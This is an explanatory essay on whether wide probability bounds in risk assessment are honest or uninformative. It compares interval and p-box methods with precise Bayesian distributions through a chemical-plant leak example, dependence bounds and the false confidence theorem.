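# Are Wide Probability Bounds Honest or Uninformative? The Dispute over Imprecise Probability in Risk Assessment

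## What the two sides disagree about

Theories of imprecise probability describe uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, or with lower and upper probabilities, instead of a single distribution. Risk analysts began using these methods in the 1990s for cases where data are too sparse to settle the inputs of a calculation. The resulting bounds can be very wide, and statisticians, engineers and philosophers still dispute whether wide bounds honestly reflect thin evidence or fail to give an answer.

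Suppose a chemical plant suffers a harmful leak only if a valve sticks, then the alarm fails to sound, and then the operator on duty misses the gauge. The plant has few records, so the engineers will say only that each step, given the steps before it, has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 in a given year. One analyst, Ines, multiplies the three lowest values and then the three highest, and reports that the probability of a leak lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000, a range of six orders of magnitude. Her colleague Tom treats every value within each range as equally likely and the three values as unrelated, and reports a single figure of about 1 in 7,800, although nothing in the plant's records singles it out.

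Ines, a bounds advocate, believes that when evidence is sparse, an assessor should report bounds, meaning a lower and an upper limit on a quantity, a probability or a whole distribution. Tom, a precise Bayesian, believes an assessor should express all uncertainty as a single probability distribution.

### The terms

A risk model is a formula or chain of events used to compute a risk from input quantities. The model here multiplies three probabilities. Its inputs can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the world, such as the way a river's highest level changes from year to year. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world, such as not knowing the height of a flood wall that nobody has measured. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Ferson, Kreinovich and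 colleagues (2003) note that more study can generally reduce epistemic uncertainty but can only improve the description of aleatory uncertainty.

Real questions often mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) give the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Whether he was inside was mainly a matter of missing knowledge (epistemic), and whether the raid would succeed was mainly a matter of chance (aleatoric). The terms also mean different things to different people. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers have conflated several concepts under them.

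An interval is the set of all numbers between two endpoints, such as 0.001 to 0.1 for the sticking valve. A precise distribution is a single probability distribution for an uncertain quantity. Tom's, for example, gives a probability of about one half to values above 0.05.

A probability box, or p-box, can contain more information than an interval and less than a precise distribution. It is a pair of cumulative curves, each showing, for every value, the probability that a quantity is no larger than that value. The analyst states that the unknown distribution lies between the two curves. Suppose the dose of a pollutant varies from person to person, never exceeds 10 milligrams and has a median of 2. Then between none and half of the people receive 1 milligram or less, and between half and all of them receive 5 milligrams or less. The p-box records such limits for every dose. It is equivalent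 to an interval if the analyst knows only the endpoints, and to a precise distribution if the two curves coincide. Calculation with p-boxes, called probability bounds analysis, can therefore use whatever the analyst knows about each input.

A credal set is the set of probability distributions that an assessor does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Every committee member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue these are 0 and 2/3, and for red both are 1/3.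 These bounds leave out part of what the assessor knows. Yellow also ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the two ranges alone don't show that every member gives exactly 2/3 to blue and yellow together.

Vacuous bounds rule out nothing. The usual example is a probability between 0 and 1, which is all the evidence would support for drawing blue if the assessor knew nothing about the colours in the urn. Ines's range is wide but not vacuous, because it rules out every probability above 1 in 1,000.

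### Two readings of probability

Whether Tom has made a mistake depends on what his 1 in 7,800 is supposed to measure.

On the frequency reading, a probability measures how often an event occurs over many repetitions, so it applies only to events that could in principle repeat. On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Scott Ferson's *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996) illustrates the second reading with a horse race. Most spectators give an unfavoured horse a small chance of winning, but the person who has fixed the race does not. Someone who reads probability as belief need not separate variability from ignorance, because either one makes a person unsure. On the frequency reading the two differ in kind, because not knowing how often a valve sticks is not a frequency.

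Ferson's paper is a well-known attack on the routine use of precise distributions in Monte Carlo simulation, which computes with distributions by drawing many random values from them. He says that all the paper's arguments presume a frequency reading of probability, which he admits most probability theorists have abandoned. He keeps it for a practical reason. He sees no place in public health or environmental protection for one analyst's feelings, however well trained the analyst, and he thinks that computing with them yields only "a formal calculation of suspicions".

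Ferson asked the members of a risk analysts' mailing list what they could say about the product of two quantities, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with no further information. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probabilistic answer, and most of these gave each quantity a uniform distribution and assumed independence, which makes products near the middle of the range more likely than those near the ends.

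On those assumptions, the product exceeds 0.16 with a probability of about 11%. Nothing in the question supports reading that figure as a frequency, because the first quantity might always be 0.4 and the second always 0.5, and the product would then exceed 0.16 every time. The figure is correct as a degree of belief for anyone whose opinions about the two quantities are uniform and independent. Ferson accepts that a uniform distribution may be a reasonable way to represent a single unknown number, but he calls it overconfident in risk analysis, where large values may occur far more often than the distribution implies.

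In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya argue that no single distribution can fully express ignorance, even one chosen by maximum entropy, a rule that picks the distribution that adds least to the known constraints. They grant that the rule's supporters do not claim the chosen distribution describes real variability, and they do not dispute that the rule is the best way to represent ignorance with a single distribution.

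The two sides are partly answering different questions. One side asks which frequencies the evidence allows, and the other asks what a person with that evidence should believe, so "anywhere from 0 to 100%" can be a correct answer to the first question and "11%" a correct answer to the second.

### What is left of the disagreement

Clearing this up does not end the dispute, because many bounds advocates also read probability as belief. The statistician Peter Walley defined an event's lower probability as the highest price a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. With Ellsberg's urn, a person with the credal set above would pay nothing for a bet on blue and no more than 1/3 for a bet on "not blue". A precise Bayesian who thinks blue and yellow equally likely would pay up to 1/3 and 2/3. Both people are stating beliefs, which need not involve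 frequencies.

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) state the precise Bayesian position that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. This position does not require experts to be able to state their full distributions on request. In a later paper, Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that the few statements an expert usually gives, such as some quantiles, do not identify one distribution, and that the common remedy of fitting a convenient family of curves forces the expert's beliefs into that family. The mathematician I. J. Good, as many people read him, offered a picture that fits this view, in which a precise probability function sits inside a black box and the person can get only rough comparisons out of it. The engineers' "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10" would then be an imprecise report of a more precise opinion.

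The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this missed the interesting case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he held that someone may refuse to name a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Introspection cannot remove this kind of imprecision, because it comes from the evidence.

The two sides still disagree about whether imprecise beliefs come only from human limitations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, precise Bayesians think that only limited computing power and limited self-knowledge keep people from having precise beliefs. Their opponents think that even an assessor without those limits might lack precise beliefs, and perhaps should lack them, when the evidence is poor. If the plant's engineers had unlimited time to reflect but no new data, Tom expects that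 their range would narrow to a single distribution, while Ines thinks it might properly stay as wide as it was.

It is also unsettled whether a public assessment should contain beliefs. Ferson wants them kept out, or at least clearly labelled. This is easiest to defend for events that recur, such as yearly floods or daily exposures. A harm that has never happened has no past cases to count, and Ferson quotes the risk analysts Granger Morgan and Max Henrion, who complained that interpreting probability as frequency makes it nearly useless for real decisions outside games of chance. He replies that analysts can still bound their ignorance by the ordinary methods of science. Sometimes they can, but where the limits come from somebody's judgement, as they do at the plant, the bounds contain beliefs too. The frequency interpretation then gives Ines little advantage over Tom, and her case has to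 rest on Levi's kind of argument.

### Where the positions come from

Tom's method is the older one. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all equally possible cases. He called cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about them. Later writers called this the principle of insufficient reason, and maximum entropy generalises it. George Boole rejected the principle in his *Laws of Thought* of 1854. According to Ferson and colleagues in *Whereof one cannot speak*, the statistician Ronald Fisher attributed the principle's wide acceptance mostly to people not knowing what else to do. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size at all, which is hard to reconcile with giving each of them a number.

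Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined the scattered alternatives into a full theory of statistics and did much to popularize the name "imprecise probability". In 1990 Robert Williamson and Tom Downs had published practical algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities when the analyst has only bounds on their distributions. Ferson and Ginzburg argued in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (1996) that risk analysts should treat the two separately, and that the usual way of doing so, nesting one simulation inside another, often needs assumptions nobody can justify. In August 2002 a workshop in Albuquerque set common "challenge problems" on uncertain expert knowledge. O'Hagan and Oakley's 2004 paper responded to them, objecting in part that the problems did not resemble what experts can realistically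 supply.

### Justified, informative, useful

People often confuse different questions about bounds. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya recommend p-boxes as a way to be "honest about what is known and what is unknown". Bounds are honest in this sense if the evidence justifies them. The complaint that wide bounds are uninformative is about how little they exclude, so the same range can be both honest and uninformative.

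Bounds are justified when the evidence rules out the values outside them and does not rule out the values inside. Even if the limits were multiplied correctly, Ines's range can fail this test in two ways. It is too narrow if the engineers had no grounds for the limit of 1 in 10 and operators in fact miss the gauge one time in five. It is too wide if maintenance records already show that the valve sticks less than once in fifty years.

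Whether bounds are useful depends on the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a protective measure is worth its cost. Suppose a second alarm is worth buying only if the yearly probability of a leak is above 1 in 100. Ines's whole range is below that, so the plant can do without the alarm, and nobody needs to agree on a single figure. Now suppose the alarm is cheaper and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Her range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it does not settle the decision. A narrow range from 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000 would not settle it either. Tom's estimate of 1 in 7,800 is above the threshold, so he would advise buying the alarm. But if he had treated each factor of ten within the engineers' ranges as equally likely, instead of each value, his estimate would have been about 1 in 100,000 and he would have advised against it.

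## How bounds are calculated and why they become wide

Ines's range for the leak spans six orders of magnitude, although each of her three inputs spans only two. Some of the width of a range like hers reflects missing knowledge, and some can come from a defect in the arithmetic. Only the width that reflects missing knowledge supports the claim that wide bounds are honest.

### Multiplying intervals

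Ines used interval arithmetic, which looks for the smallest and the largest result that the permitted inputs can produce. Her factors are all positive, so these are the product of the lowest values and the product of the highest:

[0.001, 0.1] × [0.001, 0.1] × [0.001, 0.1] = [0.001³, 0.1³] = [10⁻⁹, 10⁻³].

Each input's upper bound is 100 times its lower bound, and these ratios multiply, so the result's upper bound is a million times its lower bound. With ten such inputs, the result would span twenty orders of magnitude. Better knowledge of one input can narrow the result by at most that input's factor of 100. If tests fixed the alarm's failure probability at 0.01, the range for the leak would still run from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000.

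A leak has a probability of 1 in 1,000 only if all three steps are at their worst together. That combination is very unlikely under Tom's uniform distributions, but an interval can't show this because it only separates possible values from impossible ones.

The multiplication does not assume that the three steps are independent. The engineers gave each probability "given the steps before it", and for any three events

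P(valve sticks and alarm fails and operator misses) = P(valve sticks) × P(alarm fails | valve sticks) × P(operator misses | valve sticks and alarm fails),

where the upright bar means "given". This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If frost tends to jam the valve and the alarm on the same days, the alarm is more likely to fail when the valve has stuck, and the second factor already includes that. In practice, though, an engineer may answer the wrong question. Someone who looks up how often the alarm fails in general, and not how often it fails when the valve is stuck, has supplied an unconditional probability.

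### When the figures are unconditional

If all three figures are of that kind, multiplying them is justified only when the events are independent. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, give the example of two events with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that both happen is 0.06 under independence. Without that assumption an analyst can only bound it, using inequalities that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935:

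max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F)).

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, since the events must then overlap by at least the excess. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the limits are 0 and 0.2.

With three events, the lower limit on the probability that all of them occur is the sum of their probabilities minus 2, or zero if that is negative, and the upper limit is the smallest of the three probabilities. If each of the engineers' unconditional figures lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the probability of a leak can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. The top of this range is 100 times the top of Ines's. The probability would be 0.1 if a power cut with a yearly probability of 0.1 jammed the valve and disabled the alarm and the gauge,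 and nothing else caused any of the three failures. If the valve stuck only in frost and the alarm failed only in summer heat, a leak would be impossible.

Common causes of this sort are realistic. Ferson and Siegrist give the example of backup generators placed side by side, which a single flood can disable together. They add that people realised this too late in New Orleans and at Fukushima.

### Building a p-box

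An analyst who knows the mean as well as the endpoints can set tighter limits. Suppose the pollutant dose still lies between 0 and 10 milligrams, but the analyst knows that its mean is 2 milligrams and does not know its median. What share of people could receive 1 milligram or less?

Ferson and colleagues derive the answer in *Whereof one cannot speak* by a balancing argument. Call the share p. People in this group pull the mean down, so the others must pull it back up to 2. The group can be largest if its members all receive exactly 1 milligram, the most the group allows, and everyone else receives the maximum of 10. Then

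1 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 2, so p = 8/9.

For any dose x below the mean, the largest possible share of people receiving x or less is (max − mean) / (max − x). The smallest possible share is zero, because everyone might receive exactly the mean of 2 milligrams. For any dose x above the mean, at least (x − mean) / (x − min) of the people receive x or less, and everyone might. For 5 milligrams that minimum share is 3/5, so at most 40% of people receive more than 5 milligrams, whatever the shape of the distribution. Plotting both limits for every dose gives the two curves of the p-box. If the analyst knew only the minimum and maximum doses, the share receiving more than 5 milligrams could be anything from 0 to 100%.

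Similar formulas exist for other partial information, such as a mean and a variance, or a minimum, a maximum and a most common value. An analyst may also know the family of a distribution but not its exact parameters. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose mean is between 5 and 6, the p-box encloses every such curve.

### Combining two p-boxes

Most risk models add or multiply such quantities. *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Hajagos, 2004) describes a simple procedure for doing this. The analyst cuts each p-box into a list of intervals, each with its own probability. The analyst then combines every interval from one list with every interval from the other and reassembles the results into a new p-box.

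Ferson (2018), in *SIPTA Summer School*, a set of teaching slides, works through a small case. A quantity A has a probability of one third of lying in each of the intervals [1, 3], [2, 4] and [3, 5]. A quantity B has a probability of one third for each of [2, 8], [6, 10] and [8, 12]. The possible sums are:

| | B in [2, 8] | B in [6, 10] | B in [8, 12] |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in [1, 3]** | [3, 11] | [7, 13] | [9, 15] |
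| **A in [2, 4]** | [4, 12] | [8, 14] | [10, 16] |
| **A in [3, 5]** | [5, 13] | [9, 15] | [11, 17] |

If A and B are independent, each of the nine cells has a probability of 1/9. A + B can exceed 15 only in the cells [10, 16] and [11, 17], and it need not do so in either, so the chance that it exceeds 15 lies between 0 and 2/9 (about 22%).

Without independence, the probability of each cell can be anything from 0 to 1/3. Both cells lie in the column where B is in [8, 12], and the whole column has a probability of only 1/3, so the upper limit for the two cells together is also 1/3. Adding their separate upper limits would give 2/3, which is too high. For this reason, Ferson warns in his slides against adding the limits cell by cell.

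The algorithms in Williamson and Downs's *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (1990) avoid the problem by applying Fréchet's inequalities to the curves directly. Choose any two numbers x and y. If A is at most x and B is at most y, then A + B is at most x + y. And if A + B is at most x + y, then A is at most x or B is at most y, since otherwise the sum would be larger. It follows that

max(0, P(A ≤ x) + P(B ≤ y) − 1) ≤ P(A + B ≤ x + y) ≤ min(1, P(A ≤ x) + P(B ≤ y)).

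For a given total, the algorithm tries the different ways of splitting it into x and y and keeps the tightest limits it finds. With p-boxes, it uses the lower curves on the left of the formula and the upper curves on the right. In the example, splitting 15 into 5 and 10 gives the tightest limit. A never exceeds 5, and B is at most 10 with a probability of at least 2/3, so the sum exceeds 15 with a probability of at most 1/3. Multiplication works the same way, but with pairs whose product is the given number.

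### How much dependence can matter

Bounds can be wide even when every input has a precise distribution. In an example from Ferson's 1996 paper, A and B both follow lognormal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow bell curves. A has a median of 2 and a standard deviation of about 10% of its mean, while B has a median of 5 and a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean. The problem is to find the probability that the product AB exceeds 14.

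If A and B are independent, the answer is 6.5%. If they always rise and fall together, it is about twice that. If nobody knows how they are related, it can be anything from 0 to 25%. The method of Williamson and Downs gives this range, and no narrower range would be correct without some knowledge of the dependence.

The worst case can be much worse than perfect correlation, as an example from Ferson and Siegrist shows. Two quantities are each uniformly distributed between 1 and 25, and the analyst wants the chance that their sum is below 10. If the quantities are independent, the chance is between 5 and 6%. If they are always equal, both must be below 5, which has a chance of 1/6. If one is always high when the other is low, so that they always add up to 26, the chance is zero. The chance can be as high as 1/3, which happens if the second quantity is just under 10 minus the first whenever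 the first is below 9. In those cases, both quantities are in the lowest third of their range and their sum is always below 10.

In that arrangement low values go with low values overall, but within the lowest third the two quantities move in opposite directions. A single correlation coefficient cannot describe this pattern. Several analysts had proposed exploring unknown dependence by running a simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1, but Ferson points out that this covers only a small part of the possibilities. Ferson and Siegrist found that even knowing the two uniform quantities to be uncorrelated left the p-box for their sum almost as wide as knowing nothing about their relation.

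### Width that the calculation adds

Interval arithmetic can also produce width that corresponds to no ignorance at all. Suppose a plant has two identical valves that fail independently, each with a probability x between 0.2 and 0.6. The probability that the first fails and the second holds is x(1 − x). Since 1 − x lies between 0.4 and 0.8, multiplying the intervals gives

[0.2, 0.6] × [0.4, 0.8] = [0.08, 0.48].

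But 0.08 is 0.2 × 0.4, which requires x to be 0.2 in the first factor and 0.6 in the second. The upper limit of 0.48 also requires two different values of x. When x has the same value in both factors, the expression ranges from 0.16 at x = 0.2 to 0.25 at x = 0.5. This true range is less than a quarter as wide as the calculated one.

Simple interval arithmetic can make bounds too wide when an uncertain quantity appears more than once in a formula, because it treats each appearance as a separate unknown. This is called the problem of repeated variables. Risk models often repeat variables, because a component can affect several branches of an event tree and because a formula that weighs two scenarios uses both p and 1 − p. Suppose between 20% and 60% of the plant's shifts are understaffed, and the operator misses the gauge with a probability of 0.1 on either kind of shift. The overall probability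 is therefore 0.1, but simple interval arithmetic adds [0.02, 0.06] for the understaffed shifts to [0.04, 0.08] for the others and gets [0.06, 0.14].

Sometimes algebra removes the problem. The expression x(1 − x) equals 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², in which x appears once, and interval arithmetic on this form gives exactly [0.16, 0.25]. Where no such form exists, the analyst can cut the input into pieces, calculate each piece separately and join the results. The range for x(1 − x) shrinks to [0.12, 0.36] with two pieces, [0.2, 0.4] and [0.4, 0.6], and to [0.14, 0.30] with four. The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of inputs, and cutting each of ten inputs into four pieces requires about a million. Bruns, Paredis and Ferson (2006), in *Computational Methods for Decision Making Based on Imprecise Information*, judged that the method requires too much computation for realistic engineering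 problems with many imprecise inputs. They also noted that much engineering software hides its formulas from users, who then cannot rearrange them.

A third remedy is to keep track of how intermediate results depend on the inputs. In *What's Z−X, when Z = X+Y?*, Gray, De Angelis and colleagues (2021) take X and Y between −1 and 1, add them, and then subtract X again. The result should be Y, between −1 and 1, but ordinary interval arithmetic returns [−3, 3]. Their program records which pairs of values can occur together on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, and it returns [−1.08, 1.08]. They describe a similar method for p-boxes, which have the same problem. The problem is now smaller but has not gone away. In *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations*, Chen and Ferson (2025) still list interval arithmetic as needing little computation but prone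 to this widening, and most of the alternatives they list need more computation or a model that behaves simply.

P-boxes can also lose information before any calculation begins. The pollutant dose above had a mean of exactly 2 milligrams, but its two curves enclose distributions with means from about 0.2 to 5.2. An analyst who keeps only the curves and later calculates the mean total of two such doses will get a range from about 0.4 to 10.4 milligrams, although the mean must be 4 whatever the dependence between the doses. Carrying the mean along with the curves prevents this loss. *Distribution-free risk analysis* does this, combining intervals with means and variances to get tighter results than either would give alone. P-boxes can also lose information about gaps in a quantity's possible values. In their Sandia report, Ferson and colleagues note that a quantity that must lie either between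 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1 has the same p-box as one that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Guaranteed and best possible

Guaranteed bounds are easy to confuse with best possible bounds. Bounds are guaranteed if they must contain the true answer whenever the input bounds contain the true inputs and the model is correct. Guaranteed bounds are also best possible if they cannot be narrowed without excluding an answer that the available information allows. For x(1 − x), the naive range [0.08, 0.48] is guaranteed but not best possible, and [0.16, 0.25] is both. The interval [0.2, 0.25] is neither, because it excludes possible values between 0.16 and 0.2.

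Probability bounds analysis is designed to preserve the guarantee. For example, when a program replaces a smooth curve with a finite number of steps, it rounds outward so that the steps still enclose the curve. But the guarantee covers only the calculation. As Ferson puts it in his slides, "You can still be wrong, but the method won't be the reason". The engineers' limits may be wrong, or the plant could leak in a way that does not involve the valve. Limits estimated from samples also weaken the guarantee. A 95% confidence band fails to enclose the true distribution in about one case in twenty, and if an analyst combines two such bands, the assurance for the result can fall to 90%.

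The second property, that the bounds are no wider than the evidence requires, fails more often, usually because a variable appears more than once in the calculation. It can also fail when an analyst combines three or more distributions of unknown dependence two at a time, or when a p-box cannot represent everything the analyst knows, such as the exact mean of the dose. In all these cases the bounds are wider than necessary but still correct.

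### Finding the source of the width

Wide bounds can thus come from ignorance about the inputs, ignorance about how the inputs depend on each other, or artefacts of the calculation. An analyst can often separate these three sources by changing one thing at a time.

Ferson's slides include a model of an uncontrolled fire, which needs an ignition source, plenty of fuel, late detection and a failed suppression system. The evidence for these four probabilities is uneven; one comes from a small sample, for instance, while another has a precise distribution. If the four are independent, the mean probability of a fire lies between 0.00006 and 0.00119. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 0 and 0.04. Ignorance about the inputs therefore makes the upper limit about 20 times the lower one even under independence, and dropping independence raises the upper limit more than thirtyfold.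 Part of that increase might be an artefact of the calculation, because it combines more than two quantities whose dependence is unknown.

To compare inputs, Ferson recommends "pinching", in which the analyst replaces one input with a more precise hypothetical version, repeats the calculation and measures how much the answer narrows. He applied this to a model of a sea dike with six uncertain inputs. One was a factor between 3.0 and 5.2 that allowed for errors in the model itself, and pinching it reduced the uncertainty of the result by 53%. Pinching the wave height reduced it by 23%. None of the other four inputs accounted for more than 10%, so measuring the dike's blocks more carefully would have done little to narrow the result.

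Better computation can narrow bounds only by removing artefacts. Ines's calculation has none, because each probability appears in the formula only once and the figures are conditional. Her million-fold range is the narrowest that the engineers' information supports. If they had given her unconditional figures, the wider range from 0 to 0.1 would also have reflected real ignorance, but she might easily have reduced some of it by asking them how often the alarm fails when the valve is already stuck.

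The final range doesn't show why it is wide. A result of [0.08, 0.48] could come from poor evidence or from multiplying x by 1 − x carelessly. Anyone who defends a wide range as an honest report of ignorance therefore has to publish the formula and the dependence assumptions with it, and state whether the bounds are best possible.

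## The case that a precise distribution claims too much

Tom can publish his formula and his assumptions too. Bounds advocates think he would still be claiming more than he knows. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence fixes only a range for each input.
2. Many probability distributions fit that range.
3. An analyst who chooses one of them adds information that the evidence does not contain.
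4. The final figure hides the addition, and readers take it for a finding.

Nobody disputes that many distributions fit a range, but whether the evidence supports only a range depends on the case. If the plant's engineers would be very surprised to learn that the valve sticks one year in ten, they know something that the range "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10" leaves out, and Tom is right to ask them about it.

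The main dispute is over whether choosing a distribution adds information. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson and colleagues point out that an analyst who chooses a uniform distribution is claiming that all the values are equally probable. An analyst who knows only the endpoints can say only that the probabilities are unknown. The uniform is just one of infinitely many distributions with those endpoints, and one "for which there is neither evidence nor argument".

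The statistician Ryan Martin gives a similar example in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025). Someone who knows nothing about a die follows the principle of insufficient reason and gives each number from 1 to 6 a probability of 1/6, even though the die might have a 3 on half its faces or a weight that favours the 6. Someone who has established that the die is fair gives the same answer. Martin finds it unacceptable that such different states of knowledge should lead to the same assessment. A precise Bayesian can reply that the two people will disagree as soon as somebody rolls the die. After ten sixes in a row, only the first will strongly expect another six. That is true, but a reader who receives only the figure of 1/6 cannot tell which person supplied it.

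Tom could make the addition visible by repeating his calculation with other distributions. But testing every combination of five candidates for each of ten inputs would take nearly ten million runs, which is partly why Ferson and colleagues object to such studies. In practice, analysts try a few alternatives. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) complain in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* that the choice of these few is usually arbitrary.

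### The hump in the middle

Ferson's mailing-list survey shows how an extra claim can go unnoticed. Respondents who multiplied independent uniform inputs got the same range as those who gave the interval [0.06, 0.2], but their answer also put about 70% of the probability in the middle half of that range and only 1.3% in the top tenth, above 0.186.

The hump comes from the assumption of independence. The product is near 0.2 only when both factors are near their maximum, which is rare if they are independent. Ferson notes that most simulation packages of the time, including Crystal Ball and @Risk, assumed independence by default, so an analyst could make the assumption without deciding to. Two of the 55 respondents proposed a uniform distribution over the product itself, which gives the top tenth a probability of 10%. Ferson thought this a little more reasonable but still unsupported, since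 the question allows any probability from 0 to 100%. An informal poll of a mailing list can't settle who was right, but it does show that specialists disagreed about how to multiply two uncertain inputs.

In another of Ferson's problems, only one input lacks a distribution. A is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, and B follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 5. If the analyst gives A a uniform distribution, the product of A and B is below 1 about 15% of the time. But A might always be 0.2, and then the product is below 1 whenever B is below 5, which happens half the time. If A is always 0.3, the product is below 1 about 2% of the time.

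### Equally likely on which scale?

The principle of insufficient reason tells Tom to treat the values in each of the engineers' ranges as equally likely. It doesn't tell him what to count as a value. He might take equal steps in probability. He might take equal factors of ten, which gives a log-uniform distribution. Or he might think in years, because a valve with a yearly sticking probability between 0.001 and 0.1 sticks on average once in 10 to 1,000 years, and treat each number of years as equally likely. With three independent factors, the results are:

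| Equally likely | Mean of each factor | Mean probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in probability | 0.0505 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 7,800) |
| Equal factors of ten | 0.0215 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 100,000) |
| Equal steps in years | 0.0047 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |

The log-uniform answer is thirteen times smaller than the uniform one, and the answer in years is nearly 1,300 times smaller, even though all three analysts have the same evidence and follow the same principle.

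Maximum entropy does not help here. If the analyst knows only the endpoints, the rule returns a uniform distribution on whichever scale they chose. Its supporters can answer that some scales are more natural than others, and a log scale suits a quantity whose order of magnitude is unknown. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about valves and alarms, not on ignorance alone. The statistician Harold Jeffreys looked for default distributions that could be justified without treating them as descriptions of ignorance, and later work showed that his perform very well in large samples. According to Martin, statisticians still have not agreed on which defaults are right, if any are.

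The log-uniform calculation also produces a narrow answer. Its 90% range runs from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, a little over three orders of magnitude, while Ines's range spans six. The engineers' figures allow a leak probability of 1 in 1,000, more than twenty times the top of the 90% range. The narrowing grows with the number of unknown factors. A single log-uniform factor has a 1 in 6 chance of falling in the top sixth of its range on a log scale. That chance drops to 1 in 48 for the product of three such factors and to about 1 in 22,000 for the product of ten. So as the number of factors grows, an analyst who knows equally little about each one becomes more certain that the result is not extreme.

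This also results from assuming independence. The engineers' figures are conditional, so they already allow for a frost that jams the valve and the alarm together, but the errors in those figures may still be related. If the plant is badly run, all three probabilities may be near the top of their ranges. If the log-uniform factors rise and fall together perfectly, the mean becomes about 7 × 10⁻⁵, seven times its value under independence.

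These results count against default distributions, but much less against one that Tom has built by questioning the engineers about each step, since he would then have reasons for its shape.

### The false confidence theorem

In 2019 Ferson, Balch and Martin published a theorem that casts doubt on the idea that a default distribution is harmless once there are data to correct it. Their example was the risk that two satellites collide.

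In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe how NASA assesses the risk of a satellite collision. Analysts estimate how far apart two objects will pass, center a bell-shaped distribution on that estimate to allow for tracking error, and calculate how much of the distribution falls within the objects' combined radius. Operators typically move a satellite if the resulting probability of collision is at least 1 in 10,000.

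Suppose the combined radius R is 10 metres and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the tracking error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions, and the analyst starts from a flat prior, meaning that all positions were equally likely before the data came in, the probability of collision is

1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²).

When the measurements point to a direct hit, the calculated probability of collision is 86% for an error of 5 metres, 39% for 10 metres, 0.5% for 100 metres and 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, for a kilometre. Worse data therefore make the satellites look safer. A measured direct hit gives the highest probability, so once the error exceeds about 700 metres, no measurement can bring the probability up to NASA's threshold.

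Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident they are not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but nothing we have observed shows that they are apart.

The theorem generalises the example. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, state it for any method that turns data into a probability distribution for an unknown quantity θ, provided the distribution's density is bounded. Choose a high level of belief, 1 − α, and a high frequency, p. Whatever the true value of θ, there is a set A that does not contain it and for which

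P(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p,

where P refers to repeated samples of data. For example, some false statement will receive a probability of at least 95% in at least 99% of samples.

The proof takes an interval around the true value, so small that the method hardly ever gives it more than 5% probability. The statement "θ is outside this interval" is false, yet it almost always gets at least 95%, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains that a false hypothesis consists of many small possibilities, each false but not fully refuted by the data, and that their small probabilities can add up to a large one.

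The theorem can look trivial when stated like this. One reader of *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and remarking that, before the shot, everyone would have expected the bullet to land outside it. Carmichael and Williams agree that the mere existence of such sets need not worry anyone. The sets matter only if they include statements that people care about.

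*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) shows that, under a simple model, the affected statements include those that place the unknown outside a convex region such as a disc, as "the satellites will miss each other" does. Carmichael and Williams found severe cases among products and ratios, which are common in risk models. In one of their simulations, the true product of two unknowns was 10 and the analyst had one observation bearing on each. In practically every sample, the standard Bayesian calculation gave less than half the probability to the range from 4 to 16. In another simulation, the true ratio of two averages was 10. Even with 100 observations of each quantity, the range from 6 to 14 received a probability of 5% or less in over 80% of samples. The noise was so large that the data contained almost no information about the ratio, which makes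 the calculation's confidence that it lay outside that range more worrying.

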